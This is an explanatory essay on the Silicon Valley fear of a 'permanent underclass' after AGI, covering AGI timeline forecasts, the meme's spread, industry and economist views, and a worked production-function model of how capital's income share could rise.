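# The race to secure a personal position before AGI and the fear of a permanent underclass

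## What the fear of a permanent underclass claims

The fear of a permanent underclass is that people who own little when artificial intelligence replaces human labor will never again be able to rise by working. The phrase spread among technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2025 on, half as a joke. Those who use it seriously want wealth, company shares or a job at a leading AI company now, because they think no amount of effort will get them any of these later.

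The fear is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will end people's chance to move up economically. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people can, though many forecasters use a narrower definition.

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote about the belief for *The New York Times*, describes it without claiming to hold it in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the professor Rory Truex. In this scenario, rich people rent machines that work better and more cheaply than any employee, and workers lose the ability to earn wages and, with it, their leverage. Class positions then freeze, and people without capital live on welfare if they are lucky and do menial physical work if they are not. Sun calls the phrase "permanent underclass" a meme and a hyperbole in many respects.

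### Capital, labor and lock-in

Labor is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is the things people have built and own that help produce other things, such as factories, data centers and software, and the money that can pay for them. A hospital nurse lives almost entirely on what she earns from labor. She also owns a little capital if her pension fund holds company shares, though she cannot use it until she retires. An engineer at a young AI company also draws a salary, but part of her pay is equity, or ownership in the company, which vests (becomes hers) in installments over several years. If the company's value rises tenfold, so does that part of her wealth, regardless of how hard she works.

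Economists divide a country's income into the labor share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets. If a country earns 100 and workers receive 60, the labor share is 60%. If a machine takes over a nurse's job and the hospital pays the machine's owner instead of the nurse, the labor share falls, even if the country as a whole is richer.

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fifth of the population owned all the wealth in equal parts and everybody else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 0.8. The coefficient measures inequality at one moment, so two countries can have the same coefficient even if families in one trade places every generation and families in the other never do. Lock-in is a state in which relative wealth or power can no longer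 change much, and it can happen at a high Gini coefficient or a modest one.

### The four links

Put as an argument, the fear is a chain:

1. AI comes to replace most human labor.
2. Income then flows to the owners of capital.
3. People without capital can no longer rise by working.
4. So the years before AGI are the last chance to acquire a position.

The claim that AI will replace most labor is a forecast about both technology and the employers who have to adopt it. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, which contains one of the fuller versions of the argument, defines the outcome as one in which human work has no more than trivial market value across the vast majority of tasks that people now do for pay, because AI does them better, faster or cheaper. A country could have a terrible decade of layoffs without coming near that. Truex told Sun that, as far as he can tell, most economists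 expect disruption but nothing like 40% permanent unemployment. Sun thinks that people in the AI industry generalize too quickly from programming, where training data is plentiful, the context is on the computer and anyone can check whether the code runs. Most jobs lack those features.

The economic part of the claim is that income would shift from workers to the owners of capital. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that money is bad at buying talent today. Investors often cannot recognize a brilliant person in a field they do not know, there are few such people, and some of them care more about their art or mathematics than about the offer. As a result, a small startup can beat a company with vastly more money. AI workers would remove each obstacle, since anyone who can pay for the computing power could copy the best one, competition among copies would push the price down, and a copy would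 have no artistic vision to protect. Owners could then turn capital directly into work. How far workers' share of income would fall depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists study with formal models.

Outsiders would lose any way to rise through work. A venture fund that can run hundreds of startups with AI staff, for example, would not need a penniless founder. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but *The Intelligence Curse* rates this as unlikely. It cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality in which all the large past reductions came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. It adds that governments competing for AI would be courting the holders of capital. The one exception it allows is a new political movement that gains support very fast.

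I would put less weight on that history than believers do, at least for the bleakest version. It concerns the leveling of fortunes, which is a much bigger change than keeping people out of poverty, and plenty of countries have paid pensions and benefits in peacetime. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a best case that is something like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but nobody's rank ever changes. In its worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires rules over everyone else. "Permanent underclass" therefore covers two fears, destitution and a fixed social order, and a generous basic income would end the destitution without making the order any less fixed.

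The last-chance conclusion combines a forecast about timing with a political assumption that the law and whoever holds power will keep honoring property acquired before AGI. It is also advice that only some people can follow. Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* describes Silicon Valley acquaintances who considered about $10 million the minimum for escaping the underclass, and one friend who wanted $50 million so that his parents and siblings could escape too. A few more years of overtime might get the engineer to $10 million if her shares do well, but they will not get the nurse there.

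The argument fails if any of its four steps does. If someone gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Believers reasonably answer that even a small chance of permanent ruin for one's family can justify a few years of very hard work. That answer holds only if the work actually protects the family, and it ignores what the person gives up in the roughly three cases out of four where the argument fails.

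The belief matters for AI risk because people who expect a particular winner may start to serve that winner. In international politics, bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or rising power for safety or a share of the gains. Someone who expects one company, government or AI system to decide everyone's position has a motive to do this while the outcome is still open.

### How long the window would be

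How much time people think is left depends on their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AGI will arrive. Suppose the engineer joins her company in January 2027 and her shares vest evenly over four years. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, a quarter of her first grant will have vested. If it arrives in 2050, she will have had time for five full grants to vest, and a nurse who is 30 today will have worked most of her career.

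Both dates have serious defenders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, under the same condition, is 2047. After accounting for the chance that the panel never agrees by 2100, the experts' forecasts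 imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the even-odds date falls somewhat later than 2050. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of separate questions.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts much earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives medians of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. Those dates are for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nearly everybody outside software could still be employed then, so the gap between 2028 and 2050 overstates the disagreement. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon other abilities would follow. The group expects automated coding to lead to automated AI research, which would then bring those abilities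 quickly, whereas Sun's point about programming suggests that they could take a long time.

In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little. Brendan Halstead, giving his own numbers for the first time, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The forecast dates moved sharply in November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks examining AI research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control of the process.

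Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, still put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

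These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but by late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive had called for one, with support from several rival companies and opposition from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

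Other close observers don't fully accept the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warns against any plan that fails if the crucial events come in 2027, and equally against any plan that fails if they come later. He is writing about humanity's safety, but the warning applies just as well to a savings plan.

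In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while he finds real work inside OpenAI and Google far messier. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's charts had projected. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. His evidence and METR's therefore come largely from different companies, and both could be right.

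Some forecasts are too vague to use. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". As Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the report doesn't define AGI in a way that would let anyone score that prediction next year. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers an online survey of 103 AI researchers, also from October, which defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% never. The sample is small, but if the 22.3% are right, AGI in this sense has arrived while nurses and engineers still earn wages, so it cannot be the event that the underclass argument depends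 on.

An older and much larger survey shows how much wording alone can change an answer. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* summarizes the responses of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. I wouldn't rely on either after three years of fast progress. But the underclass argument depends on occupations disappearing, including physical ones, and the 2026 forecasts cover less than that. The Forecasting Research Institute left physical work out of its definition, and the AI Futures milestones concern coding, research and white-collar work. The nurse, whose job is largely physical, may have more time than the engineer, who worries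 more.

Track records somewhat favor the early dates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. These results are a reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate, though 18 months of benchmarks and products is weak evidence about the end of wage labor.

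Individual forecasters also change their estimates a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 in December 2022, although the earlier entries are partly reconstructions and do not all refer to the same milestone. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that he and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A saver who relied on his forecasts would have expected about fifty years to prepare in 2018, ten in late 2020 and fewer than five at the end of 2022. The 2025 revisions would have added some time, and the 2026 revisions would have removed most of it.

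## How the phrase spread, and who believes it

The word "underclass" came out of an earlier scare about automation. In *Notes on the permanent underclass*, michael-dean-k writes that the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal coined the word in his 1963 book *Challenge to Affluence*. Sun (2026) writes in her *New York Times* essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, that Americans used it in the 1960s for factory workers whom the postwar automation boom had left behind.

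By the 1980s, scholars such as Isabel Sawhill were using "underclass" in a different sense, for a group of very poor Americans whom they associated with crime, dependency and other social problems. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* says that this group was once the subject of acts of Congress, and that most experts blamed a mixture of social causes and government policy. It says Silicon Valley's choice of the same word is probably a coincidence. Many of the people who now joke about joining an underclass earn six figures, whereas those the word described in the 1980s were already poor.

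Accounts of the modern phrase often begin with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. In *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'*, a *Guardian* column of 15 October 2025, Van Badham credited him with predicting a permanent underclass. But Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* reports that he never appears to have used the phrase in public. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) did argue that AGI was plausible by 2027, and the joke depends on an early date for AGI.

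In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, Scott Alexander links to three articles that he says inspired the meme, by "Laine, Bear, and Trammell/Dwarkesh". The last, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, came out at the end of December 2025, too late to have inspired a joke that had already appeared in newspapers. Rudolf Laine's article is a better candidate. It is almost certainly *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which he later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*.

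Laine added a note to that essay because so many readers had misunderstood it. They took "capital" to mean only money, though he also meant factories and data centers, and they thought his main concern was inequality between people. He was more worried that a society with no need for human work would have less reason to care about humans. The meme keeps the reading he rejected and presents his warning about everyone's future as advice for individuals.

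### The joke reaches the newspapers

The joke's standard form is "You have [blank] months to escape the permanent underclass," where the blank is the speaker's AGI timeline, as City Journal explains. Accounts on X such as @creatine_cycle passed it around in 2025, mostly among engineers who had watched AI models improve and felt a mixture of awe and dread. The AI engineer and writer swyx calls it gallows humor in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts can fill in a small number, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would write a number close to 300.

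By mid-October 2025, Kyle Chayka's column in *The New Yorker* had brought the phrase to people who don't follow AI. That autumn the San Francisco Standard quoted Sheridan Clayborne, a young man working at AI startups who took the idea seriously. "This is the last chance to build generational wealth," he said, and urged people to make money before they joined the permanent underclass. Tim Higgins repeated the remark in a *Wall Street Journal* column, which To Vima republished in January 2026.

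Higgins also exposed a fake quotation that spread on Facebook, X and LinkedIn weeks after Clayborne's remark. The posts claimed that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called 2025 to 2030 possibly the last major chance for ordinary people to build wealth through technology. Huang is one of the best-known opponents of this last-chance theory. He had described AI as an equalizing force, and he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that automation would make some of today's valuables much less valuable. Ma (2026) reports in *Fortune* that by the spring of 2026 Huang was openly criticizing predictions of mass job losses, which he thinks will backfire.

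### What people in the industry tell a reporter

The fullest reporting on who holds the belief is Sun's essay, which the *Times* published on 30 April 2026. She spent two and a half months on it and interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists, policy experts and policymakers, according to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*. She writes that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is in serious trouble and have no idea what to do about it. Her sources were gloomier about jobs in private and more optimistic when she was recording. Sun told Truex that, according to one person she spoke to, chief executives were replacing staff with AI and had started with overseas contractors because those cuts would provoke less backlash. The same person warned her that the executives would not go on the record.

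Fifty interviews can't establish what share of the industry thinks this way, and outsiders can't check what anonymous sources said. Still, the gap between the private and public remarks is informative. Employees whose companies restrict what they can say have good reason to sound cheerful in public, but less obvious reason to fake despair to a reporter who has promised not to name them.

Their fears are usually milder than the meme. Sun told Truex that she would not call the permanent underclass a common, sincere belief among most people in Silicon Valley. But she said the vast majority of the AI workers she knows expect AI, by default, to increase inequality and make it harder to move up. That expectation includes much of the argument's first two steps but not the third, because moving up could become harder without becoming impossible.

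A minority fully believes the prediction. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who dropped out of Stanford, told Sun that his peers think one future model will make it impossible to build a software company and one future robot will do all physical labor, so this year is the last chance to take part. *The permanent underclass*, a post on the forum LessWrong inspired by the meme, gives a more detailed version. It accepts that class divisions will become fixed but expects some government, company or rich individual to hand out an income, and compares this to China's *dibao* program, which paid cash to 75 million people at its peak in 2011.

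The post also draws a comparison with China's *hukou* system, under which rural families who move to a city for work have little claim on its schools and health care. The author says people leave that status mainly through family connections or Communist Party membership, and rarely by working harder. So the post ends by advising readers to accumulate as much capital as possible now or become extremely good at social games. The second option weakens the theory, because an underclass that people can leave by cultivating the right patrons isn't permanent, even if honest work alone won't get them out.

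Other people use the fear to sell something. Saxifrage's *Escape the Permanent Underclass* treats it as a reason to pay for AI subscriptions. It argues that someone who doesn't get full use out of a $20-a-month account will never learn enough to justify a $200 one, and will not be productive enough to afford the $20,000 agents that come later. Higgins quotes Rohin Dhar, a San Francisco real-estate agent, who advised people to buy a house before the big AI companies go public. In February 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor told a room of tech workers that people don't want to be in the permanent underclass, and that donors could give politicians a winning message for less than the AI industry spends in an hour, which is about $80 million at the $700 billion a year he cited.

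People with something to sell may also believe their pitch. Dhar told Higgins that he went into real estate partly because he expected AI wealth to set off a housing boom. Shor had polling to support his case, including a finding that 79% of voters worry that the government has no plan to protect workers.

After Sun's essay, the phrase spread well beyond the industry. Sun told Truex that the two most common replies on Instagram were references to pitchforks and comments that America already has an underclass, so tech workers should not be surprised to find themselves vulnerable too. A WeChat commentary contrasted Americans' political worry about inequality with a "save yourself" attitude in China, where, it said, every article urges readers to learn AI quickly or get on board before it is too late. Sun's 24-year-old cousin in China scoffed at the idea that AI was keeping graduates out of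 work, saying that the country simply has too many people. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* extends the idea of a permanent underclass to countries, arguing that those without a leading AI of their own could permanently lose the ability to compete.

### Amodei's warning and Altman's retreat

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent use of the word in January 2026, when he published an essay of roughly 20,000 words on the risks of AI. He warned of an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass" of people with "lower intellectual ability", whose work AI would overtake first, and he expected the group to grow as the models improved. In the meme, who falls into the underclass depends instead on what they own on the day AGI arrives, so it would include a brilliant engineer with no savings, who would be safe for a while in Amodei's version.

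Amodei had already spent much of the previous year predicting that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear by 2030. He worries more about the political effects, and told Axios in 2025 that the balance of power in a democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. In his January essay, he raises the possibility of paying employees long after they stop providing economic value in the traditional sense, and says Anthropic is considering several options for its own staff.

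OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has softened his warnings about AI and jobs. In 2021 he predicted that AI would be able to do almost any job within decades, and that most people would end up worse off unless governments adapted. In June 2025 he still said, on his brother Jack's podcast, that a lot of jobs would go away. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, he also described customer service jobs as "totally, totally gone" in the near future. At a bank's conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026, he said he was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*.

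Altman's concession was mostly about what had happened so far, and Moneywise notes that he did not completely rule out his earlier forecast. The data so far support his concession. The Yale Budget Lab, which tracks AI's effects on American workers, compared jobs highly exposed to AI with the rest, from the release of ChatGPT to March 2026. It found no significant difference in how fast the mix of occupations was changing or in how long people stayed unemployed. Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that there don't seem to be major macroeconomic effects at the moment. These findings count against forecasts of an immediate collapse, but they are much weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every job, because no such AI existed during the period the lab studied.

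Anthropic's position that spring was less clear. In the same week as Altman's remarks, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was a real possibility of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), which interpreted this as the company doubling down. Yet *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back AI jobs apocalypse* reports that Amodei conceded that automation may expand the work people do. Olah and Amodei could both be right if AI creates work for some years and replaces it later.

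### The doubters

Sun writes that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. The economists she cites disagree mainly about the long run. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who also works with Anthropic's research institute, suggests that no human job is safe once AI outperforms people at everything. David Autor of MIT expects new industries to keep appearing, including ones as hard to imagine now as flight attendants were for earlier generations. There is more agreement about the near term. Many analysts expect AI to take over more office work and displaced workers to struggle to retrain. Employment has already fallen among young people in exposed occupations such as software engineering and customer service. The Yale figures don't contradict this, because an average over the whole workforce can hide a decline among young programmers.

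Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, says that economists admit technology causes short-run adjustment problems but rarely mention that "the short run can be a lifetime". A customer service agent who loses her job at 50 gains little from an industry that starts hiring when she is 70. Her situation is still different from being in a permanent underclass, since her children could work in the new industry.

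Investors have rejected the underclass idea more confidently. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it crazy, and his colleague David George wrote a longer reply based on the Jevons paradox. When something gets cheaper, people often buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. Cheaper software should mean more software and more work for the people who make it, and George cites software hiring so far as evidence. Sun replies that more demand for software need not mean more demand for programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, currently does better than junior engineers but not senior ones, so companies want more seniors and fewer juniors. If the agents keep improving, companies may not need either group.

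The economist Alex Imas makes a different case, that spending will shift toward services in which people value a human presence, such as care, coaching and teaching. Sun agrees but doubts that everyone will be able to afford those services. When her therapist doubled the hourly rate, Sun stopped going and talked to Claude more. If most people served the rich and made do with chatbots themselves, there would be plenty of jobs, but society would look a lot like the fixed social order that believers fear.

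Even so, Sun is about 50% confident that there will be no mass jobs apocalypse over the medium term, because most jobs involve physical work, personal relationships or legal protection that makes them hard to automate. She does expect layoffs in some kinds of office work and a wider wealth gap.

Some doubters focus less on the forecast than on the people who make it. Alexander writes that poor people aren't the ones spreading the meme, since they are already in the underclass and don't worry much about whether it is permanent. He thinks it preys on neurotic, well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that only future oligarchs will have a good time. There is evidence for this. In 2026, the venture capitalist Deedy Das set off a debate over whether someone earning $500,000 a year in San Francisco is still in the underclass, and young tech workers often compare themselves with peers at the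 leading AI companies who already have enough to retire. City Journal adds a local explanation: San Francisco's engineers pass some of the country's most visible homelessness on their way to work, and may imagine themselves one piece of bad luck away from it.

Status anxiety explains well why the phrase caught on among people on $300,000 salaries, but it isn't evidence for or against AI replacing their labor. Anxious people can still be right about a threat, and AI has in fact transformed the work of software engineers. The explanation also doesn't fit Sun's anonymous sources very well, because several of them had good prospects themselves and were worried about those of an average 22-year-old.

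Another suspicion is that AI companies talk about job losses because it helps them raise money, since a company that could replace half of all office workers would be worth a fortune. Investors do seem to like the idea of AI replacing workers. Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, laid off nearly half its staff in March 2026 and credited AI coding agents, and its shares jumped 25% in after-hours trading. Gimbel thinks some companies blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales and margins. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that Huang called the motives of rival chief executives who sound the alarm "deeply conflicted". He was talking about their requests for regulation, though, and Nvidia has its own interest in the public feeling optimistic about AI.

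Sun rejects the marketing theory. She told Truex that the warnings made nobody like Anthropic more, and that both Amodei and Altman softened them once they were preparing to sell shares to the public and feared a political backlash. She concludes that they had meant what they said. The timing is weaker evidence than she thinks, because someone using the warnings as marketing would also have softened them then. Private investors may be thrilled by the end of office work, but voters and small shareholders are not. The economics blogger Noah Smith also treats the change as a matter of salesmanship. In a May 2026 post quoted in Precariat Musings' *AI's permanent underclass problem*, he calls the old message a bad sales pitch and says it makes sense for the industry to adopt a more reassuring one.

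Sun's sources were more alarmed in private than in public, which is better evidence of sincerity because a publicity campaign would produce the opposite. Several told her that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, and his team gave low priority to research that might reflect badly on AI, including long-run economic forecasts. Lehane says he wanted work that would inform policy, not "niche" academic studies. Either way, a company that hoped to profit from fear about jobs would have had good reason to publish the forecasts.

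## The economic argument that wealth positions could freeze

Rudolf Laine published the fullest early version of the argument in December 2024, under the name L Rudolf L. He begins with the difficulty of buying talent. His main example is Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Bezos had $4.7 billion available when he started the company, and Blue Origin was much better funded than SpaceX for most of its history. SpaceX still beat it, with exceptional people and a more intense culture. If both companies could have rented copies of the same AI engineers, Bezos's money would probably have decided the contest.

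Laine then argues that citizens have leverage because governments have to listen to people whose work they need. A strike in an important industry hurts, and no ruler can ignore an army that might refuse orders. Citizens can also promise that the country will be stronger in ten years if the state invests in them. Once AI runs the economy and the army, strikes and mutinies no longer threaten the government, and the promise is no longer true.

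Laine gives three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, greater affluence, and self-interest. AI that replaces labor would add to affluence but remove the self-interested reason. An industrial state needs skilled workers, a middle class with money to spend, and enough freedom for science to flourish, whereas a feudal lord did better by taking whatever the peasants could spare and spending it on war. Laine thinks that states with labor-replacing AI would have little reason even to exploit people, who would be irrelevant. A government competing with its neighbors would gain more from another data center than from another school.

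*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Autor and Kausik (2026) write in *Resolving the automation paradox* that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control such economies, wages make up a small part of income, and democracy fares badly. Their counterexample is Norway, which puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that existing institutions matter a great deal. Laine agrees that democracy is the best protection people have, but only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

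This is the weakest step in the essay, because an incentive doesn't determine what a government will do. Rich democracies already spend a large part of their budgets on retired people, who produce almost nothing for the market but vote. However, no country has yet had nearly its whole population in that position.

The last step of Laine's argument is about outsiders, people who start without money or power and end up with a lot of either. He expects most of their routes to close. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, so he expects human achievement in the hard sciences to last only a few more years. A flood of AI-written ideologies would make it harder for any human thinker to stand out. Politics is the route most likely to stay open, because voters will probably want a human in the job and politicians write the rules, but few people could take it. For most people, social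 rank would depend on what a relative did before AGI.

He is not predicting poverty. By his calculation, if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their fortunes would have to double 16 times for that 1% to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months. He also wrote that he would be sad if anyone read the essay and took a job in quantitative finance.

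### Hammers and hands

All of this assumes that machines can replace workers rather than just help them, a difference economists have studied for decades. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. Piketty said this happens because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

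They argue that he was wrong about the past because capital and labor have been complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the number of hammers grows, each one earns less and employers will pay more for workers. They compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls, while everyone who drinks water gains.

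The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when relative prices change. Accumulating capital raises the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. At 1, the share stays constant because the falling return on capital offsets the growing amount of it. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, reviewed 31 published estimates and found 26 of them below 1, with a median of 0.52. Trammell and Patel cite a later review of 2,419 estimates that also suggests an elasticity below 1 for the United States. Autor and Kausik newly estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries taken together, though the second estimate is so imprecise that 1 is well within its margin of error.

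All these studies measured economies in which machines needed people to run them. They are good evidence against Piketty's account of history but weak evidence about an economy in which robots build, operate and repair other robots. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 when labor stops being a bottleneck. This doesn't require every job to disappear, only that each human product has a machine-made alternative that customers regard as a fairly close substitute. If some important work still needs people, demand for that work would soar and the labor share could even rise, which economists call the Baumol effect.

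### A worked example

The usual way to put numbers on this is a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of capital and labor. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution s is:

Y = A × [a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p]^(1/p), where p = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of productivity. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the work capital does. If competition pays capital and labor what they add to output, and k is capital per worker, then:

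capital share = a × k^p / (a × k^p + 1 − a)

If a is 0.35 and k starts at 1, owners begin with 35% of income. Suppose capital per worker then grows tenfold.

With s at 0.6, p is −2/3 and 10^p is about 0.215. The capital share becomes 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.65), or about 10%. Wages more than double. The owners hold ten times as much capital, but their total income halves, as it did for the people with the oases.

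With s at 2, p is 1/2 and 10^p is about 3.16. The capital share becomes 1.107 / (1.107 + 0.65), or about 63%. The owners' income is more than five times what it was, while wages have still risen by about 76%.

A fall in labor's share of income doesn't have to mean falling pay. Using historical data, Autor and Kausik attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labor's share, because the automation that reduced it also raised output. Their result assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because a few companies had gained the power to overcharge, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

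The example also assumes that the economy accumulates more capital of the same kind, but AI could change the weight a by moving tasks from people to machines. If a jumped from 0.35 to 0.70 before anyone had built more machines, wages would fall by more than half. With s at 2, capital per worker would have to grow about sevenfold for wages to recover. Wages could therefore stay low for a decade even if they eventually rose higher than ever.

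### Does the capital share reach 100%?

Trammell and Patel say that the share of income paid to robot owners will rise to 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that the share will rise, but objects that it could go from 30% to 70% and stop.

He sees two ways for labor's share to vanish. One is that machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything, which he says would make labor worthless. In the formula above, though, even with an infinite elasticity, a person can still earn what it costs to rent the machine that would do her job. That wage may be too little to live on, but it isn't zero, and labor's share goes to zero only as machines multiply. So both of his routes also require capital to keep growing without end.

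People keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation (wear and obsolescence) plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht calls impatience and puts at 3–5% a year. With s at 2, a at 0.35 and productivity A at 1, the return on capital starts at 35% and falls as capital accumulates, but never below 0.35 squared, or 12.25%. If investors require a return below 12.25%, they never stop adding capital. If they require more, they eventually stop, and the capital share settles at 12.25% divided by the required return.

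| Required return (impatience plus depreciation) | Capital per worker | Capital share | Wages against the start | Capital per worker, in years of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 35% | – | 1.5 |
| 29% | stops at 1.8 | 42% | up 13% | 2.5 |
| 19% | stops at 11.4 | 64% | up 83% | 9.6 |
| 9% | grows forever | approaches 100% | rise without limit | rises without limit |

These numbers are illustrative and depend on the chosen values, since nobody has measured the elasticity or the weight for an economy that runs on advanced AI. Albrecht's own example uses a required return of 33% (30% depreciation plus 3% impatience), which in this setup would stop the capital share at about 37%.

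He sets the figure so high because the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors want compensation for the lost value. Trammell and Patel's own sources support him. Capital has traditionally depreciated at 5–10% a year, while one study they cite found 30% for GPUs, the chips that run AI. With 3% added for impatience, traditional capital needs a return of 8–13%, a range that includes the 12.25% floor, whereas GPUs need about 33%.

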